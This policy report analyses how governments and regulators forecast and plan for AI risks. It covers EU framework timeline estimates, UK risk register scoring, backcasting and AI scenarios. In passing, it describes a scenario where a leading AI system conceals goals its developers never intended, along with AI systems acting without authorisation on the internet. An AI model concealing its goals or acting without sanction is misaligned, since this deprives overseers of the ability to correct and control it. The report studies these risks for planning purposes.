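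These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". Companies may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other developers, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's August 2025 template for such frameworks has a separate section for the estimates, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

Both forms satisfy the Code, but only probabilities attached to dates supply a value of q and can be scored later. Suppose a company's next biological tier is a model that raises novices' success in a laboratory trial by 10 percentage points. If the company gives a 20% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, can later compute a Brier score for each date. If the company writes only "2027 to 2030", the AI Office cannot tell whether that range was supposed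 to contain the true date half the time or nearly always.

Companies must separately estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which corresponds to r₁. The Code is even looser about this estimate, which they may express as numbers, a score such as "moderate", or a grid that combines probability and impact. One of the Code's example grid entries is "probability: unlikely", with no range attached. On the UK yardstick, "unlikely" means 25–35%, about 20 times the experts' 1.5% for an epidemic, but a company might use it for one chance in a thousand.

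The Code partly corrects for past errors by requiring companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The virology test is an obvious case to include, since most forecasters' predictions were at least five years too late. A company that estimates the next tier is four years away should therefore not assume that it has four years to prepare its safeguards.

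Companies must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a framework or an update. The AI Office can therefore compare the dates that several developers give for similar capabilities, including dates that outsiders may never see. It may not have the staff to do so. In a statement released with the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and recommended that it set up a foresight unit.

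## AI in the UK National Risk Register

The UK government estimates how likely national emergencies are and publishes many of the results in its National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Emergency planners, businesses and charities use the register to decide what to prepare for. It gives likelihoods for pandemics, floods and cyber attacks, but the government treats AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse.

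### How a risk gets its score

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which assesses how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do, and leads the response. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK Government gives the example of a national power cut. The energy department would work with the system operator to restore power, while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools.

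For each risk, owners and outside experts define a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the scenario for river flooding as a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The published likelihood is for a flood of that severity, so smaller floods can be much more likely than the published figure.

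The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. This is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these threats can change much faster.

For non-malicious risks, risk owners use data, modelling and expert analysis. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), for malicious risks they weigh attackers' intent, attackers' capability and the vulnerability of targets, then use the PHIA yardstick to reach a single percentage. The published method includes no formula for combining these three factors. AI could plausibly raise attackers' capability quickly without changing their intent, so the result depends on how much weight the risk owner gives each factor.

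Owners also score the harm in seven areas, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine these into an overall impact score from 1 to 5. On the scale for deaths, a 5 means more than 1,000. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the assessments, and each score has a confidence rating.

### Five bands for rare events

The percentage determines a likelihood score from 1 to 5. The last column below lists the yardstick phrases the government matched to each score in the 2025 edition.

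| Score | Chance of happening at least once in the period | Matching yardstick phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Unlikely; realistic probability; likely; highly likely; almost certain |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |

The 2026 edition keeps the same bands and periods, but its likelihood phrases are confusing. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20% on the PHIA yardstick and 5–25% in the register. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government also calls a 5–25% likelihood "High", because it is high compared with the other risks. A reader could therefore see the same pandemic risk called both "high" and "highly unlikely".

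The top band is too broad for many AI forecasts. The NCSC judged fully automated cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027, and thought it "almost certain" that AI would make hacking more effective. Both would score 5 on the register's scale. The government accepts this because it expects everything in the assessment to be fairly improbable.

The register's scale distinguishes between very rare events better than the yardstick does. The two annual epidemic risks from the biological risk survey, 0.3% and 1.5%, come to about 0.6% and 3% over two years. Both are a "remote chance" on the yardstick, but the first would score 2 on the register's scale and the second would score 3.

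To protect sensitive information, the government groups some similar risks and publishes the average of their scores. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* page on gas infrastructure shows the average score for all cyber attacks on infrastructure instead of a score for gas.

Averaging scores can make a group of risks look safer than it is. Suppose one attack has a 0.5% chance (score 2) and another has a 15% chance (score 4). Their average score is 3, which means a 1–5% chance. But if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one happening is just over 15%, which scores 4. An operator who plans for the published average could underestimate the attack that matters most to it.

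### AI from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 edition separated acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. It classed AI as a chronic risk. The government wrote on the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* page for that edition that AI could increase disinformation or, if handled badly, make the economy less competitive, but it gave no likelihood for either. The underlying classified assessment dated from 2022, so it was at least seven months old when the register came out in August 2023.

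The government published the next edition, *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), on 16 January 2025. It repeated the same general sentences about AI, although NCSC had published a detailed assessment of AI and hacking a year earlier. It also listed AI's use and capability among the chronic risks the government was assessing separately, and explained that estimating probabilities works less well for widespread, long-lasting risks.

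The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published on 8 July, reports the results of that separate work. It covers 26 risks over the medium to long term and has a chapter on AI. This gave planners a public account of AI as a national risk, but the register's five likelihood bands do not apply to it.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and had already covered AI as a chronic risk. In a separate answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the science department pointed to AISI's work when asked whether the government's risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate.

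The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, contains 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports seven new risks and connects the new cyber risks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. The new risks include cyber attacks on data centres, water systems and police systems, a widespread digital failure, and interference in democracy. None of the new risks that the government named in its announcement or guide is an AI scenario with its own likelihood.

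Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the new entries. In the water scenario, an attacker installs destructive malware in a company's control systems, and recovery could take several months. The data centre, water and police attacks each have a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a "moderate" impact. Because the three scores are identical, they may be a group average, as in the 2023 edition. If so, the likelihood of the water attack alone isn't public.

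The likelihood of the digital failure ranges from 1% to over 25%. This range may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it is too wide to help an operator much in deciding how much to spend on backups. The entry on democratic interference includes attacks on election systems, foreign interference and "deterioration of the online information space". AI-generated disinformation could contribute to that deterioration, but the description Infosecurity Magazine quotes does not mention AI.

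AI can still affect the scores, because owners must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The UK Government notes in its guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and allow less skilled people to carry them out. But it doesn't publish the likelihood of the water attack with and without AI. If AI had raised the likelihood from 6% to 24%, the register wouldn't show the change, because both figures fall in the 5–25% band.

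The register's likelihoods are also easy to confuse with ministers' broader warnings. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan said a major cyber attack on Britain, like a recent one on Australian healthcare, was "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. His warning does not contradict the register's 5–25% likelihood, because he gave no date and described a different kind of attack. But a hospital manager who read both could reasonably wonder which to plan for.

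### Converting between two and five years

The government uses one scale for malicious and non-malicious risks to allow what it calls "like-for-like comparison". But a 20% chance over two years is a much greater danger than a 20% chance over five. If the risk stays constant, an analyst can convert between the two periods:

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₅)^(2/5)

Here p₅ is the chance of at least one event in five years, and p₂ is the chance of at least one in two years. For p₅ = 25%, p₂ is 1 − 0.75^0.4, or about 11%. The table converts each of the register's bands in both directions.

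| Score | Published band | A five-year risk, over two years | A two-year risk, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 11% | Over 51% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2–11% | 12–51% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.4–2% | 2.5–12% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.08–0.4% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.08% | Under 0.5% |

The pandemic and the cyber attack on water both score 4 for likelihood, but over the same two years the pandemic has a 2–11% chance and the attack a 5–25% chance. The matrix makes malicious risks look less urgent than they are, so a planner dividing a budget between the two should first convert the figures to the same time period.

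The conversion only works if the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for AI-enabled attacks. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

Consider a purely illustrative attack with a 0.5% chance of happening each month. If that rate never changes, the chance of at least one attack in 24 months is about 11%. If the rate instead rises smoothly and doubles every *d* months, the chance is:

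P = 1 − exp[−h × (d / ln 2) × (2^(24/d) − 1)]

Here h is the starting monthly rate, 0.005. With a doubling time of eight months, the exponent is −0.404 and P is about 33%.

| Monthly rate doubles every | Monthly rate after 24 months | Chance within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% | 11% |
| 24 months | 1% | 16% |
| 8 months | 4% | 33% |
| 4.7 months | 17% | 68% |

The attack scores 4 on the register's scale if the rate stays constant and 5 if it doubles every eight months. The starting evidence is the same in both cases, so the score depends on an assumption about growth that the matrix does not show.

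The last two doubling times match AISI's estimates for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, but nobody has shown that the risk of an attack grows at the same rate. If operators fix their systems faster than attackers improve, the risk could fall while AI capability rises.

Watching for attacks would not reveal the growth soon enough. In the first eight months, the chance of an attack is about 4% if the rate is constant and 6% if it doubles over those months. There would probably be no attack in either case, and an official could easily take that as evidence that the original score was right. Most of the danger comes later, when the monthly rate is much higher.

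Growth in risk also affects how a five-year figure converts to a two-year one. Suppose an AI-related accident has a 25% chance of happening within five years. At constant risk, the chance in the first two years is about 11%. If the monthly rate instead doubles every eight months, that chance is only about 1%, and nearly all the danger comes in the last three years. With growth like this, a planner who used the constant-risk formula would greatly overestimate the two-year danger when starting from a five-year figure, and would underestimate the five-year danger when starting from a two-year figure.

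Separate likelihoods for each year would help. In the example with an eight-month doubling time, the chance of an attack is about 10% in the first year and, if none has happened by then, 26% in the second. If the risk did not grow, the chance would be about 6% in each year. An operator who needs a year to install new equipment would care most about the second year, but the single two-year figure of 33% does not show that year's risk separately.

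More frequent updates would also help. If the rate doubled every eight months and an analyst repeated the calculation six months later, the chance over the next 24 months would be 49% instead of 33%. The UK Government (2026) describes its approach to risk assessment as dynamic, and officials can update the classified version whenever they need to. The last three public editions, however, came out 17 and 18 months apart.

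### Reasons to leave AI unscored

Most large-scale harms from AI have no useful base rate. Officials can estimate how often serious floods happen from past records, but they have no comparable record of AI systems causing national emergencies. Any percentage they published would depend heavily on judgement, and readers might trust it more than they should.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because the government already scores rare events with little history, such as a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies. The government's method for malicious risks also relies on judgements about intent, capability and vulnerability instead of simply counting past attacks. If officials can use that method for an attack on a water company, they can also use it when the attacker has an AI agent.

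One reason not to list AI as a separate risk is that it affects many risks the register already covers. For example, the register's existing risks include an attack on a water company, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If the government added a separate entry for AI, it might count the same attack twice, or have two departments plan for the same loss of drinking water.

Emergency services can also prepare for many consequences without knowing the cause. A hospital without running water needs water tankers whether a burst main, a human hacker or an AI agent cut off the supply. The government plans for a representative set of scenarios rather than trying to list every possible cause of an emergency. This is a strong argument against writing a separate AI version of every existing risk.

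It is less convincing for an AI system that acts without anyone's instructions. Responders might have to identify the developer, find every running copy of the system and have them shut down, none of which is part of restoring a water supply. In a statement about AI models taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected.

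An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would also be difficult to classify. The government could treat it as malicious, because it involved hacking, or as an accident, because no person intended it. Its likelihood would be assessed over two years if it were classed as malicious and over five if it were classed as an accident. Two years would be more sensible, because the shorter period is meant for threats that can change quickly.

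### What a risk can lose without a score

A scored risk has a responsible department, a defined scenario and a description of the capabilities needed to respond. A chronic risk may have none of these for a sudden emergency, even if several officials are working on the subject. The February question about loss of control went to the Cabinet Office, and the related question about risk modelling went to the science department. That division may be sensible, but it does not establish who would lead the response if an autonomous AI system disrupted several hospitals overnight.

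The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after the 2023 edition that removing chronic risks from the register made it important to assess them promptly and thoroughly. It wanted the assessments to cover extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead. The government published its analysis of chronic risks almost two years after the 2023 register. A long view is useful for deciding what kind of economy or regulation Britain should have, but an emergency planner can't use it to work out how many incident responders to train by 2028.

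The government has acted on AI risk despite leaving it unscored. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 the government announced it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems and expanding the use of AI to protect its networks. Two pilot projects had already helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses.

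The announcement included few firm commitments. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that it contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. A score would not automatically provide these, but with a defined scenario, Parliament could at least ask which department was responsible, what response capability it needed and when that capability would be ready.

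The government could keep AI as a chronic risk and add one acute scenario, such as an AI system acting without authorisation and disrupting an essential service for at least 100,000 people for more than 24 hours. Officials could estimate the chance of this happening at least once within two years and mark their confidence as low. To avoid double counting, they could exclude attacks that a person ordered, which would stay under the existing cyber risks.

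Records of smaller incidents would gradually improve that estimate. The government is considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, but Polo warned that the duty might apply only to the operators of essential services. That would miss much of the evidence, because a hospital may know only that its computers stopped working, while the AI developer has the logs that could show why.

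## Planning backward from a future state

If the government added an AI scenario to its risk register, officials would know what to prepare for but not when to start. They could find the start date by working back from a stated future condition, a method called backward mapping or backcasting. The date depends heavily on how long each step takes, which planners often underestimate.

### The steps

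John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed "energy backcasting" in 1982. At the time, energy planners mostly projected past demand into the future and then built power stations to meet it. Robinson suggested choosing a desirable energy system first, then asking whether society could reach it and what policies that would require.

To turn this into a timetable, a planner states the future condition precisely enough to check, lists what must be true before it, sets a date for each precondition and subtracts the lead times. The planner also chooses indicators that would give early warning of a delay. Suppose the UK wants every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders by the end of 2030. The lead times below are illustrative.

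| Precondition | Needed by | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers have working screening systems | End of December 2030 | 12 months | End of December 2029 |
| A technical standard for screening exists | End of December 2029 | 18 months | End of June 2028 |
| A regulator has the legal power to set the standard | End of June 2028 | 15 months | End of March 2027 |

The latest start date is:

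S = T − (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

T is the target date and the Ls are the lead times of steps that must follow one another. Here they add up to 45 months, so ministers would have to begin work on a law by March 2027 to meet a goal for 2030. Steps that can run side by side do not add to the total. If the regulator hires inspectors while experts write the standard, hiring delays the plan only if it takes more than 18 months. One warning indicator could be the lack of a draft standard by March 2029, when officials would still have 21 months to speed up the remaining work or change the goal.

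### Goals and threats

Robinson's method starts from a future people want. Governments can count back from the date of an expected threat in the same way, but they can only estimate that date, not choose it as they would for a goal.

In the earlier example of hacking tasks that would take an expert 40 hours, a central estimate of 4.7 months for the doubling time means AI would be able to do them in about 25 months, but there is a 10% chance that it could do so within 19. If a defence takes 12 months to install, officials who plan for the central estimate can wait 13 months, and then have an even chance of being too late. If they will accept only a 10% chance of being late, they have to start within seven months. The start date therefore depends on how much risk of being late is acceptable, which someone has to decide because it can't be forecast.

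### The RAND workshop

RAND, an American research organisation, tried backcasting on AI with the Long Run Institute, which supplied historical material. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. Twelve people met at RAND's Washington office for seven hours on 12 June 2024. They included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had ties to one of the organisers.

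The organisers gave them two desirable futures set in 2045 and deliberately left out disasters. In Rising Choir, adapted from a competition entry, billions of people make public decisions directly through an AI tool, there are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. RAND staff wrote The Singularis, in which people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

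Two groups each took one future and imagined they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how that future came about. They had to describe the key actions of 2025–2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or hindered. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if that person were the book's author. Over lunch, the Long Run Institute presented historical cases about machines that replaced workers, booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups spent the afternoon revising their accounts.

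They had spent much of the morning disputing the futures. The Rising Choir group questioned the twentyfold growth, with good reason, since it would require growth of about 15% a year for 21 years. The Singularis group did sketch a path in which patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic illness, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go beyond curing disease. After the historical cases, both groups talked more about institutions and regulation. The day's two broad policy themes were balancing innovation with the public good (especially by preventing monopolies) and cooperating internationally.

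These themes would be of little use to a planner, because Lempert and colleagues report no dated list of preconditions, no lead times and no warning indicators from the workshop.

The organisers attribute some of the difficulty to the futures they supplied. Participants had not embraced these futures beforehand and had no time to write their own. By contrast, an earlier RAND exercise on ending road deaths in the US brought together people who already shared that goal. Lempert and colleagues suggest inviting a wider range of people, supporting the scenarios with more data, and adding a second day so that participants can write their own.

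The organisers believe the historical cases broadened the afternoon discussion. This is plausible, but the afternoon was also the groups' second attempt, after they had already aired their objections. The organisers did not formally evaluate the effect, but they propose surveying participants before and after future workshops, and comparing workshops with and without the historical cases.

### Five futures without likelihoods

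The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, recommends backcasting as one use of its AI scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, is built on six factors that the office considered both important and highly uncertain. The table shows each scenario's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | Meaning of a 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
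|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything cognitive | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | Many developers compete and anyone can afford the best AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | AI acts as intended and misuse is less severe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | AI runs through business and daily life | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
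| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but downloadable models nearly catch up with commercial ones, and criminals and hostile states use them for frequent attacks. AI can do most remote jobs in both Augmented Growth, where people still oversee most of its work and the economy booms, and Transformation Economy, where companies replace so many workers that unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system conceals goals its developers never intended.

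The office treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope. It argues that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, more data and calculation cannot establish these likelihoods. Probabilities would also be awkward because the real future may combine several scenarios or move from one to another, so the five probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume no new UK policy. This lets officials test their own policy ideas, but it means any probability would describe a world the government intends to change.

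Katzke (2024) argues in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably, so strategists should also use scenarios. If the likelihood of each scenario is published, departments might prepare only for the most likely one.

But a department that spends money has to judge how likely the scenarios are, even if it never writes the probabilities down. Suppose a measure costs £60 million and would prevent £300 million of losses in Take-Off but none in the other scenarios. Judged on average cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 60/300, or 20%. An official who buys it is acting as though the chance is above 20%. The official only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

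The Department of Health and Social Care made such a choice when it adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it thought the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Open Frontier, one of the two it dropped, includes frequent attacks on critical infrastructure and rogue AI systems that cause service outages, and it scores lower on security than two of the three the department kept. A hospital planner who used only those three could overlook a future in which AI progress slows but attacks still get worse.

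Other groups have found it hard to avoid the question of likelihood. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* reports sharp disagreements at a workshop on AI and work about financing and about how likely each scenario was. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, tried a compromise. They built four scenarios for 2030 and then asked workshop participants to give probabilities for specific questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the figures as authoritative. The approach is still promising, because a forecaster can put a probability on a specific event without saying which whole scenario will come true.

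### What the scenarios offer over two years

The five scenarios differ little in AI capability until the end of 2028. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, while the big changes in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029. A two-year forecast made in December 2026 would end just as the scenarios diverge. Officials therefore have to start any measure with a lead time of more than two years before they can tell from capability trends which scenario they are in.

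Other indicators might distinguish between the scenarios sooner. Downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by about 18 months in Transformation Economy, but by much less in Open Frontier, so officials could track that gap. The Government Office for Science asks departments to consider what they would need to monitor, but lets them choose the indicators.

The two middle scenarios, in which progress "continues", assume slower progress than the measured trend. The office cites METR's 12-hour task horizon from February 2026 and a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, AI would reach software tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2028. One middle scenario has AI completing month-long tasks by 2030, and the other from 2029. The office reasonably explains that METR's tasks are tidier than most work and that the scenarios are not a simple extrapolation.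 But a department preparing for AI that writes and attacks software may have less time than the middle scenarios imply.

### The 2023 scenarios and what happened

The Government Office for Science developed an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 and released it in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team removed the least plausible, leaving 13, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting. Because the five were selected for variety, the fact that a policy works in four of them does not mean it has an 80% chance of working.

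The office gave no probabilities for its scenarios, and they contain fewer dated numbers than *AI 2027*, which had enough for its authors to grade at least its pace. But the office described turning points in 2025, which readers can now compare with events. The table covers two of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Turning point in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips | Did not happen |
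| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers make progress with less computing power | Happened, most visibly with China's DeepSeek |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Hostile actors stand ready to use new open tools | Unclear; the spies Anthropic caught used a commercial model |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centre shortages push developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose systems became more capable and autonomous |
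| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised products bring AI companies higher returns | Unclear, but general-purpose developers' revenue grew several-fold |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | High inflation leads firms to replace workers with AI | UK inflation stayed above target, but its effect on automation is unclear |

DeepSeek released its model in January 2025 after training it at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. The scenario was right about cheaper open models but wrong that a war-related chip shortage would lead to them, so a planner watching only for a war would have missed the change. Scarcity may still have played a part, because American export controls had restricted Chinese companies' access to chips.

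The lower end of the 2023 capability range was also too low. It assumed that AI in 2030 could only respond when a person prompted it, but AI agents were already carrying out long series of actions in 2025. In the new set, the office replaced a scenario called AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, explaining that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". That is a judgement about likelihood, although the office says it does not judge how likely the scenarios are.

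### Options that work in every scenario

A planner can reduce the need for probabilities by looking for measures that help in every scenario. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, did this for Europe in *AI Preparedness*. Its five scenarios are Plateau, in which progress slows; Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; Arms Race, between the US and China; Diplomacy, in which an AI incident or evidence of catastrophic risk leads countries to cooperate; and Takeoff, in which AI automates its own development.

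Evaluators rated more than forty measures for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, stated how confidently they would recommend each one, and voted for their top ten. CFG kept twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

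Six of the twenty are "very urgent", including AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Another is a unified EU capital market. CFG considers it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where developers need enormous investment, and useful but less urgent in Plateau. It also rates the measure as very difficult and low in political tractability. A policy can therefore fail for political reasons even if it would be useful in every scenario.

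These ratings are structured expert opinion, and CFG used the same scenarios to find the options and to test them. An option could do well in all five scenarios and still fail in a future they don't cover.

Favouring measures that work in every scenario can also exclude useful insurance against one of them. Suppose measure A brings a net benefit of £20 million in every scenario, while measure B loses £10 million in four scenarios but brings £300 million in Takeoff. A is the more robust choice, but B has the higher average benefit if the chance of Takeoff is above about 10%. CFG acknowledges that it prioritised robust measures over highly scenario-specific ones. A government should therefore consider measures like B separately, using at least a rough probability for the scenario in which they help.

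CFG also warns governments against adopting only some of the measures on its list, because many of them depend on one another. A shared European AI laboratory, for example, would need the computing capacity that another measure provides. If all twenty measures are necessary, success is unlikely. Even if each had a 90% chance of adoption, independently of the others, the chance that all would be adopted is only 12%.

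### When lead times slip

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It gave companies two years to prepare for its duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and three years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the first deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the second from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original first deadline.

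The lead time for the first set of duties therefore grew from 24 months to 40. One reason was that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these by April 2025, but they missed that date. A planner who had listed the standards as a precondition would have had a warning 15 months before the duties were originally due to apply.

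The postponement may have been sensible, since companies cannot follow standards that do not exist. But an employer who had counted on the law to make hiring software safer from August 2026 needs other safeguards for the 16 months after that. AI will keep improving over those months, and if its task horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow nearly elevenfold.

If the standard in the DNA example were also 16 months late, the screening goal would move from the end of 2030 to April 2032. Even if each of the three steps has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is only 0.8³, or about 51%, assuming delays are independent. To allow for delays, the planner can start earlier, leave spare time between steps or prepare a temporary measure.

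A plan for a threat can misjudge both when the threat will arrive and when the safeguard will take effect. Forecasters in the biological risk survey expected AI to match top virologists at least five years later than it did. The EU's first duties for high-risk AI systems will apply 16 months later than planned. If a capability arrives early and the safeguard against it arrives late, the unprotected period lasts as long as the two errors combined.

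### Evidence that it improves decisions

The three projects provide almost no evidence on whether backward mapping leads to better decisions. RAND did not formally evaluate its workshop. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, so officials evidently find them useful, but their decisions may not have improved. The health department interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether its versions of the scenarios were credible and complete, but these interviews did not test the resulting policies.

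In experiments with individuals planning their own tasks, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin found that people who planned backward from the end predicted later finishing times, and were less over-optimistic, than people who planned forward (*Backward planning*, 2016). This is encouraging for anyone estimating lead times, but a personal project is far simpler than a law that needs ministers, standards bodies and hundreds of companies to act in sequence.

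If half of ordinary plans finish on time and backward mapping raises that share to 70%, a proper trial with government teams would need about 93 teams using each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to wait years for the plans to finish.

Departments could learn sooner how accurate their planned dates are by attaching probabilities to them. An official might give a 70% chance that the DNA screening standard will be ready by December 2029, and a 90% chance that the regulator will have its powers by June 2028. Auditors could score these forecasts as each date passed, and the department could use the errors to set more realistic lead times in its next plan.

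## A worked plan for legacy systems in critical infrastructure

In a lecture in June 2026, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology, meaning equipment and software so old that the maker no longer fixes it or the operator cannot easily update it. According to RUSI, which hosted the lecture, NCSC judges that attackers will "likely" do this "at scale" across critical national infrastructure by 2028. A water company that runs its pumps from a twenty-year-old control computer could use that judgement to decide what to fix first, but its planners would have to fill in several details themselves.

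Accounts of the speech differ on both the probability band and the event it describes. RUSI's account and Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) have "likely" and "at scale". ITPro's account and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) have "highly likely" and do not mention scale in the judgement. Both versions could be right, since attackers are more likely to do something at all than to do it at scale. The plan below uses RUSI's version because large-scale attacks are what would justify a national programme. That version is also safer for budgeting, because a measure worth buying at 55–75% is still worth buying at 80–90%.

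### A settling rule

"By 2028" is as ambiguous as "by 2027" was in the 2025 assessment. Read strictly, it means by the end of December 2027, which is 13 months from the start of December 2026. If it means by the end of 2028, there are 25 months. NCSC's November headline, "within two years", supports the later date, but it introduced a different set of judgements, so a careful planner should work out the consequences of both readings.

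Ten incidents is a reasonable minimum for exploitation "at scale". CPO Magazine reports that three known flaws, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, accounted for 29 of the incidents NCSC helped with in an earlier review, or about ten per flaw. Ten is also about 5% of the roughly 200 infrastructure incidents NCSC handled in the year to May 2026.

The judgement could then count as true if, within any 12-month period ending by 31 December 2028, attackers use AI to break into at least ten UK infrastructure operators in at least three sectors. In each case they must have exploited a publicly known flaw in a product that its maker no longer supports. NCSC must confirm each intrusion and judge it at least "likely" that the attackers used AI to find or exploit the flaw. A scorer can apply the same test with a deadline one year earlier to check whether the judgement was also true on the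 strict reading.

This rule counts an intrusion when the attacker gets in, even if nothing breaks, because counting only outages would miss attackers who gain access for later use. Horne said hostile states were already establishing footholds in infrastructure that they could use to cause mass disruption in a conflict. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign that mostly targeted American infrastructure.

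Operators may take months to discover an intrusion, so the scorer should wait until the end of 2029 for NCSC to confirm those from 2028. Some will still go undiscovered, which makes low forecasts look more accurate than they are, and the scorer should say so next to the result.

The rule also keeps the June judgement separate from NCSC's November judgement about AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks. A single attack on a hospital could make the November judgement true, but it would count as only one of the ten operators the June judgement requires.

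### Counting back from both dates

This plan aims to have operators isolate the legacy systems whose failure would interrupt an essential service, and to do so before attackers exploit such systems at scale. Operators can isolate a system by cutting its connections to the internet and the office network, or by sending all its data through a tightly controlled gateway.

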